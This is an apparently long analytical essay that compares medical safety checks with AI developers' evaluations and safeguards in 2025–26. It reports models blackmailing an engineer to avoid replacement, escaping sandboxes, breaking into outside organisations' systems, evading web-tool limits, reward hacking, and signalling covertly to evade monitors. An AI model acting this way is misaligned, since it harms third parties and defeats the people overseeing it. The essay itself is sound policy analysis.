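Obstetricians had a similar reason for hope when electronic fetal monitors appeared in the 1960s. A lack of oxygen during labour can injure or kill a baby, and it often changes the baby's heart rate. Midwives, nurses and doctors had previously listened to the heartbeat at intervals, but the new machine recorded it continuously, alongside the mother's contractions. The first commercial model went on sale in the United States in 1968, and within ten years hospitals were using monitors in half of California's deliveries, according to the medical centre UT Southwestern.

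Most of the evidence came after that. Cochrane's *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* reviews 13 trials with more than 37,000 women, including one from 1985 with almost 13,000. Twelve of the trials compared continuous monitoring with listening at intervals. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Risk with continuous monitoring | Range |
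|---|---|---|
| Baby dies during or shortly after labour | 14% lower | 41% lower to 23% higher |
| Newborn has seizures | 50% lower | 69% lower to 20% lower |
| Child has cerebral palsy | 75% higher | 16% lower to 263% higher |
| Caesarean | 63% higher | 29% higher to 107% higher |
| Birth with forceps or suction | 15% higher | 1% higher to 33% higher |

Monitoring clearly reduced seizures and increased caesareans, but the trials did not show that it prevented deaths or cerebral palsy. Dakkak, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Continuous External Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring During Labor* that monitoring 667 women prevents one seizure and leads to 15 extra caesareans. The seizures may not have been the kind that signals lasting damage. Ostrem‐Niemcewicz, Holm and Kane Low (2026) report in *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* that when researchers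 followed up the affected babies at age four, they found as many children with cerebral palsy in one group as in the other.

The monitor could still save some lives. About one baby in 300 died in the trials, so a 14% reduction, if real, would save about one in 2,100. *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, 2025) also cites an observational study of 1.7 million births in which infant mortality was lower among monitored babies. But in a country where nearly everyone has a monitor, the few who go without probably differ in other ways too. The trials also have a weakness, because women in the large 1985 trial had one-to-one care throughout labour, which many hospitals cannot provide. Still, for a healthy woman whose nurse or midwife has time to listen to the baby's heartbeat, there is little evidence that the monitor is worth the added risk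 of surgery.

The main difference from the oximeter is that a false alarm can lead to an operation the mother does not need. A fetal heart-rate trace is an indirect and ambiguous sign of trouble, and doctors can misread it. A plausible mechanism was enough to justify the oximeter, a cheap check with a harmless response, but it was much weaker support for a check that can lead to surgery.

### Why hospitals kept the monitor

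Use of the monitor kept growing despite the disappointing trials. *ACOG Recommendations for Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (Coughlin and Huntzinger, 2005) reports that American doctors used it for 62% of pregnant women in 1988, 74% in 1992 and 85% in 2002. The figure is now nearly 90%, and worrying traces are the reason for 27.3% of first caesareans.

De Vries, Kane Low and colleagues tried to find out why in *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice* (2025). In 2018 and 2019 they spent 121 hours watching staff on the maternity unit of a large teaching hospital. Its policy allowed staff to listen at intervals when a pregnancy was healthy, but most women had continuous monitoring anyway. Many staff knew the research. One obstetrician, whose patient had lost a baby while staff were listening at intervals, thought even a very rare benefit could outweigh the harm of unwanted surgery. That is a reasonable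 way to weigh the two outcomes, but it assumes a benefit that the trials did not find.

Staff also feared lawsuits. Obstetricians say that nobody sues them for doing a caesarean, only for failing to do one. In earlier research, De Vries and colleagues had found that courts usually side with common practice when it conflicts with the best evidence, and that doctors who follow their professional association's advice over common practice often lose. A hospital that gives better care may therefore run a greater legal risk. In its guideline, ACOG accepts listening at intervals for low-risk women, but says that nobody should treat the guideline as a statement of the standard of care. The anaesthetists, by contrast, had wanted their rules to carry legal weight.

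The monitor does not protect doctors well either. In one experiment an obstetrician described, experts approved of how colleagues had responded to certain traces. Six months later, the experts saw the same traces, this time with a bad outcome reported, and said the doctors should have acted differently. A trace can also be the main evidence against a hospital. KFF Health News' *As States Lose OB-GYNs, Some Look To Limit Medical Malpractice Risk* describes a Utah case in which a woman waited nearly 12 hours for an emergency caesarean after the monitor showed signs of distress. Her daughter was born with brain damage, and in 2025 a judge awarded the family $951 million.

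Over time the maternity unit had also come to depend on the machine, which made it harder to return to the older method of listening at intervals, even for staff who preferred it. Screens at a central station let one nurse watch several patients, so listening would have taken more staff time. Doctors could read a trace without trusting a nurse they had never met, which mattered on a unit with 200 nurses and about 40 doctors on call for low-risk patients. Young doctors had not learned the older method, and one medical student who had spent five weeks on the unit did not know what the alternative to the machine was.

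Hospitals have tried to get better results from continuous monitoring by improving how staff read the traces. But in a trial of 47,062 women, software that interpreted the traces did not improve results for mothers or babies. A much simpler change had more effect on the unit that De Vries and colleagues studied, where a committee made listening at intervals the default in the electronic records and required anyone who wanted continuous monitoring to select a risk factor. Staff then used listening at intervals more often for the women who were suited to it.

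### When to test a check

Common use is weak evidence that a check works, particularly when practitioners adopt it out of fear of being sued. Nearly all American anaesthetists use oximeters and nearly all maternity units use fetal monitors, but the case for oximeters is much stronger.

Once a check is routine, it may be too late for a proper trial. Pedersen and colleagues found no randomised trial of oximeters published after 2006, and doubt there will be another large one, because many anaesthetists will not work without the device. Eichhorn thinks a trial of the monitoring rules as a whole would have been unethical, since one group of patients would have had no monitoring. Researchers could test fetal monitors even after the devices became common, because someone still listened to the baby's heartbeat in the comparison group. Nobody has compared monitoring the heartbeat with not monitoring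 it at all.

Waiting for proof would also have put patients at risk. At the rate Eichhorn found, about 80 of every ten million healthy patients would have had an accident that better monitoring might have prevented. But the profession could have introduced oximeters and gathered evidence at the same time. In 1986 there were not enough oximeters for every operating theatre. If the first ones had gone to hospitals chosen at random, no patient would have lost anything, and a nationwide comparison might have included enough patients to detect a change in rare accidents.

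At a workshop described in the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Review and Oversight Issues in Research Involving Standard of Care Interventions* (2015), Susan Ellenberg of the University of Pennsylvania's medical school pointed out that when the evidence is unclear, ordinary care often depends on a doctor's habits. Random assignment could then be an improvement, although some doctors would object to leaving a patient's treatment to chance.

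### When departures from a rule become normal

People can also drift away from a safe rule without ever deciding to abandon it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and their designers assumed that hot gas would not damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They investigated and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and the flights continued. When they found more damage after later flights, they explained that too and widened the range they considered acceptable. The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the company that made the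 boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers questioned their evidence, and the company's own managers overruled them. The engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when the burden of proof should have been on the managers.

Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, though many people accused them of knowingly breaking the rules to keep to a schedule. The danger had grown through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable at the time. This makes the people involved less blameworthy, but it doesn't make the launch any safer. The crew was owed the same care throughout, even though accepted practice had shifted with each flight. The record of success was also much less reassuring than it felt, because twenty-four flights without a disaster are consistent, at the 95% level, with a risk of nearly 12% per launch.

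Departing from a rule does not always mean drifting into danger. A maternity unit that goes back to checking the baby's heartbeat at intervals, instead of monitoring it continuously, departs from accepted practice, but it has support from trials that compared the harm from the two methods. When NASA departed from its rules for the shuttle, its main evidence was that earlier flights had returned safely.

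Anaesthetists had drifted in a similar way before 1986. Eichhorn recalls that even in the 1980s some of them left unconscious patients on a ventilator while they took a break or fetched equipment. The patient was nearly always fine when they came back, so experience gave them little reason to stop. The profession banned the habit outright only after some well-publicised injuries and the lawsuits that followed.

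## How AI evaluations and safeguards moved from experiment to expected practice

AI developers' safety checks go through roughly the same stages as medical ones, but so fast that a check can become routine before anyone knows how well it works. Fetal monitors took years to become common, while filters that block requests for help with biological weapons spread from one leading AI company to four in about three months. By late 2026, five important checks had reached very different stages.

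| Check | Early use | What moved it along | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 2023 | Rivals' example, an international pledge, then laws | Routine |
| Filters on weapons-related requests | May 2025 | Models approaching a danger threshold | Routine at the leading companies |
| Alignment assessments in system cards | May 2025 | Alarming test results, then incidents | Established at Anthropic and OpenAI, but few frameworks mention the danger |
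| Outside review of a company's risk assessment | 2025–26 | Distrust of self-assessment, then incidents | Experimental |
| Isolation from the live internet | Summer and autumn 2026 | Break-ins by the companies' own models | In force at two leading companies, for now |

### The spread of safety frameworks

Several of these checks became company policy through safety frameworks. The testing organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI announced in October that it was working on a similar policy and published its Preparedness Framework in December. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies committed to such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a policy, so at least eight of the twenty signatories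 had not.

Laws in California and the European Union have since made much of this customary practice mandatory for the largest developers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal requirements, while its older *Preparedness Framework* also covers practices that go beyond them.

METR counted how many of the twelve policies contained each of nine elements:

| Element | Companies |
|---|---|
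| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Oversight, internal or external | 12 |
| A procedure for changing the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

Every company had given itself a way to change its policy, but only seven had undertaken to test their models at full strength.

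The companies also agreed much more about some dangers than others. Eleven of the twelve policies covered chemical or biological weapons. Six covered AI that automates AI research, and three covered misalignment or loss of control. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation, and only the coding company Magic listed a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own.

These figures cover only what companies wrote down, so they have the same weakness as the count of tugs with radios on board. They also go out of date quickly. METR counted Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but two months later Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause and kept only promises that depend on what its competitors do.

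### Testing for dangerous capabilities

In an early example of a formal capability check, OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. The first model it reviewed was GPT-4. Anthropic's 2023 policy then scheduled a full round of testing at least every three months.

Anthropic first planned to choose tests in advance and strengthen its safeguards if a model's results were bad. In October 2024 it replaced these tests with a requirement to argue, from all the available evidence, that a model was still far enough from the threshold for stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The new approach let testers use better methods as they appeared, but it also made the result depend more on the company's judgment.

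That judgment has become harder. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, although its policy required such a report only for models over the threshold. OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra, the model that helped prompt its August pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use and applied its strictest controls without waiting for proof of how dangerous the model was.

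Developers used to test mainly to show that a model was harmless. They now sometimes add protections because they cannot show this, which is closer to what precaution requires. A frontier developer that released a model without testing for weapons and hacking abilities would fall well below accepted practice. Such testing is routine in general, but particular tests, such as the exercise in the warehouse example, are still unusual.

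### Filters against weapons requests

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 behind classifiers designed to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that in one test the model made participants 2.5 times as successful at planning tasks related to biological weapons. That result was just below the level that required stricter safeguards, but Anthropic applied them anyway. It left Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, under the lower standard.

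By the end of August, three competitors had followed. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4. Each company acknowledged that its model might help extremists make biological weapons and announced safeguards in response. Until then the companies had said their models lacked dangerous abilities, but Stein-Perlman thought their published tests did not support that claim.

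The companies probably acted partly in imitation of Anthropic and partly because their models were reaching similar levels of ability at about the same time. Most of them had already written policies that called for safeguards at that level. xAI's timing looks more like imitation, since it released Grok 4 in July and announced only in August that the model needed these protections.

Developers quickly adopted filters, but they agreed much less on how to prove that the filters worked. Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic and OpenAI had published reasonable plans and decent evidence, while Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI wrote only that it had "deployed filters", and its model still answered direct questions about making the nerve gas sarin. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that xAI might have made its filters narrow on purpose. Still, in August 2025 a developer could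 match accepted practice without giving outsiders any good reason to think its filter would stop a determined user.

Anthropic first tried the method as a safeguard against biological weapons, and within about a year extended it to hacking. Its generally released models now have classifiers that block requests to develop malware or write attack code, while selected testers and partners get versions with fewer restrictions.

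### Alignment assessments

The system card for Claude Opus 4 included Anthropic's first detailed alignment assessment, a set of tests for harmful tendencies. In one test, the model learned from emails that a newer model might replace it and threatened to reveal an engineer's private information. According to The Decoder, it chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when told that its replacement would have the same values. Anthropic published the finding and released the model. Companies reported alignment assessments to the public, but models did not have to achieve a fixed score.

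The practice spread partly through cooperation. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's models. Each company relaxed some of its outer filters so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, but left out o3-pro because its testing tools did not work well with that model. The exchange subjected each company's models to tests its own staff had not designed, though both testers were still developers with an interest in the technology's success.

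Anthropic went further in a pilot report that year and argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage that would contribute to a later catastrophe. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a similar report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. Its current policy requires regular risk reports to include alignment evaluations of each model they cover.

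Practice was ahead of written policy on misalignment. According to METR's list, neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's named misalignment among the dangers it covered, but both companies were already testing for it. The policies alone therefore understated how common such testing was.

After models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, Anthropic found that they had disregarded or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both faults, so the assessments had identified the right weaknesses but not how serious they could become. A company that finds a mild fault needs to test it under greater pressure, such as by giving the model a task it cannot finish by permitted means.

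Developers have also begun looking for these faults during training. In April 2026, before the break-ins came to light, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning practice tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems, including ways to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later experiment on the effects of such faults, in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real sets of tasks that a model could cheat on. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on biological weapons to please a grader. The researchers also ran several of Anthropic's released models through the hacking simulations, and none behaved as badly.

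Another AI model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment cannot show how often such a model would do real damage. But it gives developers a good reason to inspect training tasks, which takes less effort than finding the fault in a finished model. OpenAI now also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

### Outside review

Outsiders have tested companies' models for years, but companies began much more recently to let them judge the companies' own arguments that the risk is acceptable. All twelve frameworks in METR's count provided for some kind of oversight, though the overseer could be a committee of the company's own board.

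Anthropic's policy now sets out a procedure for outside review. Reviewers receive the risk report with cuts only where the law requires them or to protect Anthropic's legal rights, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company as long as they protect confidential information. The reviewing organisation, the people who work on the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. This rule partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry about testers with ties to the companies they examine.

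The reviewers have limited power. A full review is required only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one at other times. Reviewers get the report at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic wants to work towards finishing reviews before the board considers the report, but does not yet require this. Until it does, a critical review may embarrass the company without changing the original decision.

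Anthropic calls the arrangement "an experiment" and notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. The break-ins led to a separate investigation by METR, under an initial eight-week agreement that both sides can extend. OpenAI has also announced its embedded assessors, so two leading companies are now trying outside scrutiny, but they have not settled on a common form. We cannot yet say that a competitor without outside scrutiny falls below accepted practice. It may still owe the public an outside opinion, because a company that profits from a release is badly placed to judge the risk alone.

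### Cutting models off from the internet

Developers have long run dangerous tests in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off from other systems. Anthropic later admitted that in the tests behind its first reported break-ins, it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the way the environment was set up. It discovered the problem by reviewing its own records after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had used an unknown software flaw to escape a sandbox. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day.

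A week later, Anthropic reported three break-ins, the earliest from April. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. The model stopped when it inferred that the company wasn't part of the exercise. According to Anthropic, none of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions. If OpenAI had kept its own incident secret, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find these cases.

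Anthropic did not join OpenAI's training pause in August, but at the end of the month it revealed that it had suspended its own riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models without the usual hacking safeguards to adopt a set of rules. Under these rules, hacking tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should check the setup before each one. They should first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which remain useful if someone has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false and might persuade the model that the real systems it sees are simulated.

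These rules covered hacking tests, where the first break-ins had happened. Anthropic's 9 October report dealt with models doing more ordinary work. Besides the false police tip and the misused forms, Search Engine Journal describes a model that took access tokens from a local government's property map to reach data the public normally pays for. Several models used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web tools. Anthropic then extended the cut-off to all its internal evaluations.

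The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every reported case when it tested them. That is encouraging, but the tools were designed after those cases and should be able to stop them. Anthropic was right to keep internet access restricted until it had better evidence about cases it had not seen.

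About two weeks later, OpenAI explained that it was training its frontier models offline, using a large stored copy of web material so that they could still practise browsing. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluations. OpenAI also went beyond guarding against a repeat of its previous incidents and searched for unknown weaknesses by setting AI agents to attack its defences. Some agents escaped from the virtual machines meant to contain them, and some found they could signal to one another through the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and added monitoring for models that try to work together.

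InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an earlier objection by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. Adler argued that disconnecting AI data centres would practically require moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere, and doubted that this was worth the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI seems to have avoided the problem by cutting the models off from the internet and storing the web pages they needed. This is a reason to be careful with claims that a precaution is unattainable, because a company may not look hard for a less burdensome version until an incident forces it to.

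Isolated tests are less realistic because they use a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. Developers may therefore have to accept weaker evidence about a model's behaviour to protect people outside the company during the test. That is usually the right choice, since those people did not agree to take part, but it makes supervised trials after the isolated tests more important.

By late 2026 two leading developers had cut off live internet access, Anthropic for internal evaluations and OpenAI for frontier training. Both intend to relax the restrictions when their other protections improve. A developer that kept training similar models on the live internet might not yet be violating an industry custom, but after this series of break-ins it would need an unusually good reason.

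### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

The incidents also led OpenAI to add safety cases to its procedures. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed them as a way for developers to justify training or releasing a model, and Anthropic drew on the method in its 2024 policy. But in March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) still described the debate about using them for frontier AI as nascent.

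In September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed that no company should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and that any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responded to an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

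This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which is where it should have been the night before the *Challenger* launch. A single worried executive could stop the work without proving that it was dangerous. But everyone with a veto would still work for the company. The managers would also have a personal interest in writing a persuasive case, so somebody would need to check whether it was true.

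The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's release or its use inside the company. Under the guidelines, companies should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter later, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. The automated graders that reward a model should not see its written reasoning, because the model might otherwise learn to hide its intentions from the people monitoring it.

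OpenAI relies on different protections as a model passes through its staged safety reviews. During research it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet know how far it can trust the model. Later, employees may give the model access to internal messages, code and more of the internet, so the model's own behaviour matters more. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a central control system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both extended automated monitoring to most of their internal AI agents.

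A staged review is sensible because it limits how much harm an untested model can do, but evidence from one stage may not carry over to the next. For example, testing a model without access to company messages provides little evidence about whether it would misuse them if it had access. Reviewers therefore need some evidence from limited access before they approve wider access.

By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, but two months was hardly enough to bring them up to the standard of those in aviation or nuclear power. A competitor copying the practice should adopt the requirement to justify a training run, but not assume that a document is convincing because it is called a safety case.

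### Revision and drift

While these checks spread, the companies also loosened some of their written standards. A change is probably sound if the company would have had the same reason to make it even if the old rule had been easy to meet. It looks more like drift, in Vaughan's sense, if the reason appeared only when the rule became inconvenient.

Anthropic's decision in 2024 to evaluate its models every six months instead of every three passes this test fairly well. The company had recently missed its deadline, but only by three days, and it had used the time to improve the evaluations. It explained that the short interval made teams focus on frequent evaluation instead of better methods. Six months is a long time when new models appear so often, but the current policy requires a separate risk analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model.

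Anthropic also dropped a rule that its tests should leave a wide safety margin, equivalent to a sixfold increase in the scale of a model. It had found that nobody could predict a model's abilities well enough to establish such a margin, and it instead asked its testers only for informal estimates. But poor predictions are also a reason to want a margin, so a better revision would have replaced the figure with some other allowance for error.

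The most suspicious change came on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic stopped requiring its stricter security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger from weapons-related abilities came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but Anthropic could have made it when it wrote the standard. It changed the standard just before it first had to meet it, and Stein-Perlman infers that it could not meet the old version. Stein-Perlman also objects that outsiders can often hack an insider's account, so a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders.

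Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research several times. Under the July 2026 version, a model crosses it only if overall progress speeds up dramatically or the models could replace all the company's researchers. It is not enough that progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate of progress is some evidence that it has not begun. But crossing the threshold can also trigger compulsory outside review and the promises that depend on competitors, so a narrower definition may delay both even when AI is already doing much of the research. Anthropic could avoid this problem by tying outside review to a lower threshold, and it acknowledges in its policy that easier thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible.

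The 2026 rewrite also turned some firm commitments into public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic promises to grade its own progress and to try not to lower a goal just because it cannot meet the original one. Publishing a goal can still put useful pressure on a company, but the company can explain away a missed goal more easily than a broken rule.

OpenAI loosened its framework too. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the danger levels to "high" and "critical" and moved persuasion out of the framework, leaving it to the company's rules on how models behave and how people may use them. It also moved a model's ability to copy itself into a category for further research. Concentrating on severe dangers that the company can measure is reasonable, but removing the "medium" level gives the public one less sign that a model is nearing the point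 where safeguards become compulsory. METR notes that two OpenAI models had already reached that level for biological risks.

Drift can also happen without a policy change. When Anthropic reviewed its training tasks, it found that automated monitors had correctly flagged some as flawed, but staff had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. The tasks stayed in training longer than they should have, and Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

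## How far developers' practice falls short, and by whose measure

A company can find lapses in its own practice. Anthropic, for example, found that its staff had dismissed accurate warnings about its training tasks. But measuring how far developers fall short of what they owe other people requires an outside standard. Two organisations have supplied one by scoring companies against lists of good practices. METR has instead examined whether one company's argument that its models are safe is sound.

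### Twelve policies and 65 criteria

The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in managing AI risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in nuclear power, aviation, finance and AI itself. One criterion is whether a company has stated the most risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths from a biological weapon. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, a partial treatment gets 25%, and only an exemplary one gets 100%. A framework scores higher for saying that the company "will" do something than for saying it "may consider" it.

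The researchers weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was, and gave four broad areas equal weight in the overall score.

| Area | Median company | Best company | Best of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the dangers | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
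| Who decides and who checks | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Hardly any company described how it would look for dangers it had not already listed, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

The last column takes the highest score that any company earned on each criterion. A company could therefore score three times the median by copying promises its competitors have already made. This is good evidence that each promise is practical, much as other landlords' use of safety glass was in *Trimarco*. It's weaker evidence that one company could keep all of them together, since precautions draw on the same staff and time. But many of the missing promises would take little of either, such as naming an executive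 who is responsible for risk, for which the median score was zero.

### First place with a C+

The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on much more than their written policies. Its 37 indicators range from tests for dangerous capabilities to privacy, military work and whistleblower protection. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

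Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ there, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The reviewers also criticised the leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause.

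A company can be the most careful in its industry and still take too little care, because the care required depends on the danger it creates, not on how careful its competitors are. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thinks it can be the best of the available companies and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

The same post reproduces a defence by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that a company at the frontier can raise standards for everyone by showing that responsible development is possible. Amodei lists precautions that put Anthropic at a considerable competitive disadvantage. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make one generally available until June, and so probably gave up a large part of its lead. Its biological weapons filters block so much legitimate work that competitors use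 them as a selling point against it.

These are real sacrifices, and they show that Anthropic sometimes goes well beyond accepted practice. They also count in its favour in judging how much blame it deserves. But how much the company gives up for a precaution is a poor measure of how well the precaution protects other people. The warehouse owner would want to know whether the model could still break in, and a delayed launch doesn't show whether it could.

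A low score doesn't always mean a company was careless. If its models are too weak to help anyone make a weapon or attack a network, it may owe the public fewer safeguards than Anthropic does, but it would still have to test the models well enough to know that they are weak.

### Who chose the weights

Stelling and colleagues weighted their four areas equally. If finding the dangers and deciding how much risk is acceptable each counted double, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic for first place, by about 32% to 31%. But every company would fall far short of the criteria under any weighting, because the highest score in any single area is 49%, which Anthropic received in its best one.

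The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to any passage they misread. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to write its framework. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. A company that writes its framework with the examiners' help will naturally include what they look for, which is a reason to give G42's rank little weight even if the examiners showed no favouritism.

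The grades in the *AI Safety Index* are harder to check. Each expert could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or the average of an A and a D. The difference matters for judging what care is required, because a company has more to explain if every expert finds its precautions inadequate than if a respectable minority finds them sound.

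The choice of indicators is also debatable. A company gets credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company's view on such a ban is weak evidence of how carefully it will test its next model. The institute also campaigns for stricter AI laws, though it left the grading to outside panelists. It acknowledges that the panelists' backgrounds influence their judgments.

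The two assessments rank some companies differently. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's assessment, 21% to 20%, but well below it in the *AI Safety Index*. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, while other assessments also give credit for safety research and for reports on particular models. A court would have similar trouble deciding which company was more careful, because it would have to weigh Meta's additional commitments against Google DeepMind's additional publications.

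### Documents and conduct

Like METR's count of what the frameworks contain, SaferAI's scores cover only what companies have written down, not what they do. xAI, for example, had promised to share the results of its evaluations but released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores also depend on whether a framework describes a process, not on how good the process is, so a company can score well for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is far too high.

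The *AI Safety Index* comes closer to measuring conduct, because its graders considered safety incidents and benchmark results. But they still had to take companies' own statements as true, and they could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because few disclose this. The grades also could not account for later incidents. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of the breadth of its testing, though its grade was only a C+. Then in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. One incident doesn't prove that the grade was wrong, but OpenAI's broad testing did not prevent it.

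Companies also discover lapses that no outside grader could have seen. A cybersecurity blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its weapons classifiers that had lasted eleven months before anyone noticed. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other lapses from the same disclosure, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic did not have to reveal all of this. Marking companies down for every admitted failure would reward those that kept quiet, so it is fairer to judge the lapse and the disclosure separately.

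Safety culture may matter more than any of these items, and the Future of Life Institute accepts that its method may undervalue it. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, including the system card for Astra. He resigned in October 2026, as thezvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. He argued that new rules and laws would not be enough unless the companies' culture changed too. Robinson is only one witness, but he led the writing of several system cards, which graders rely on heavily.

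### Rules from older industries

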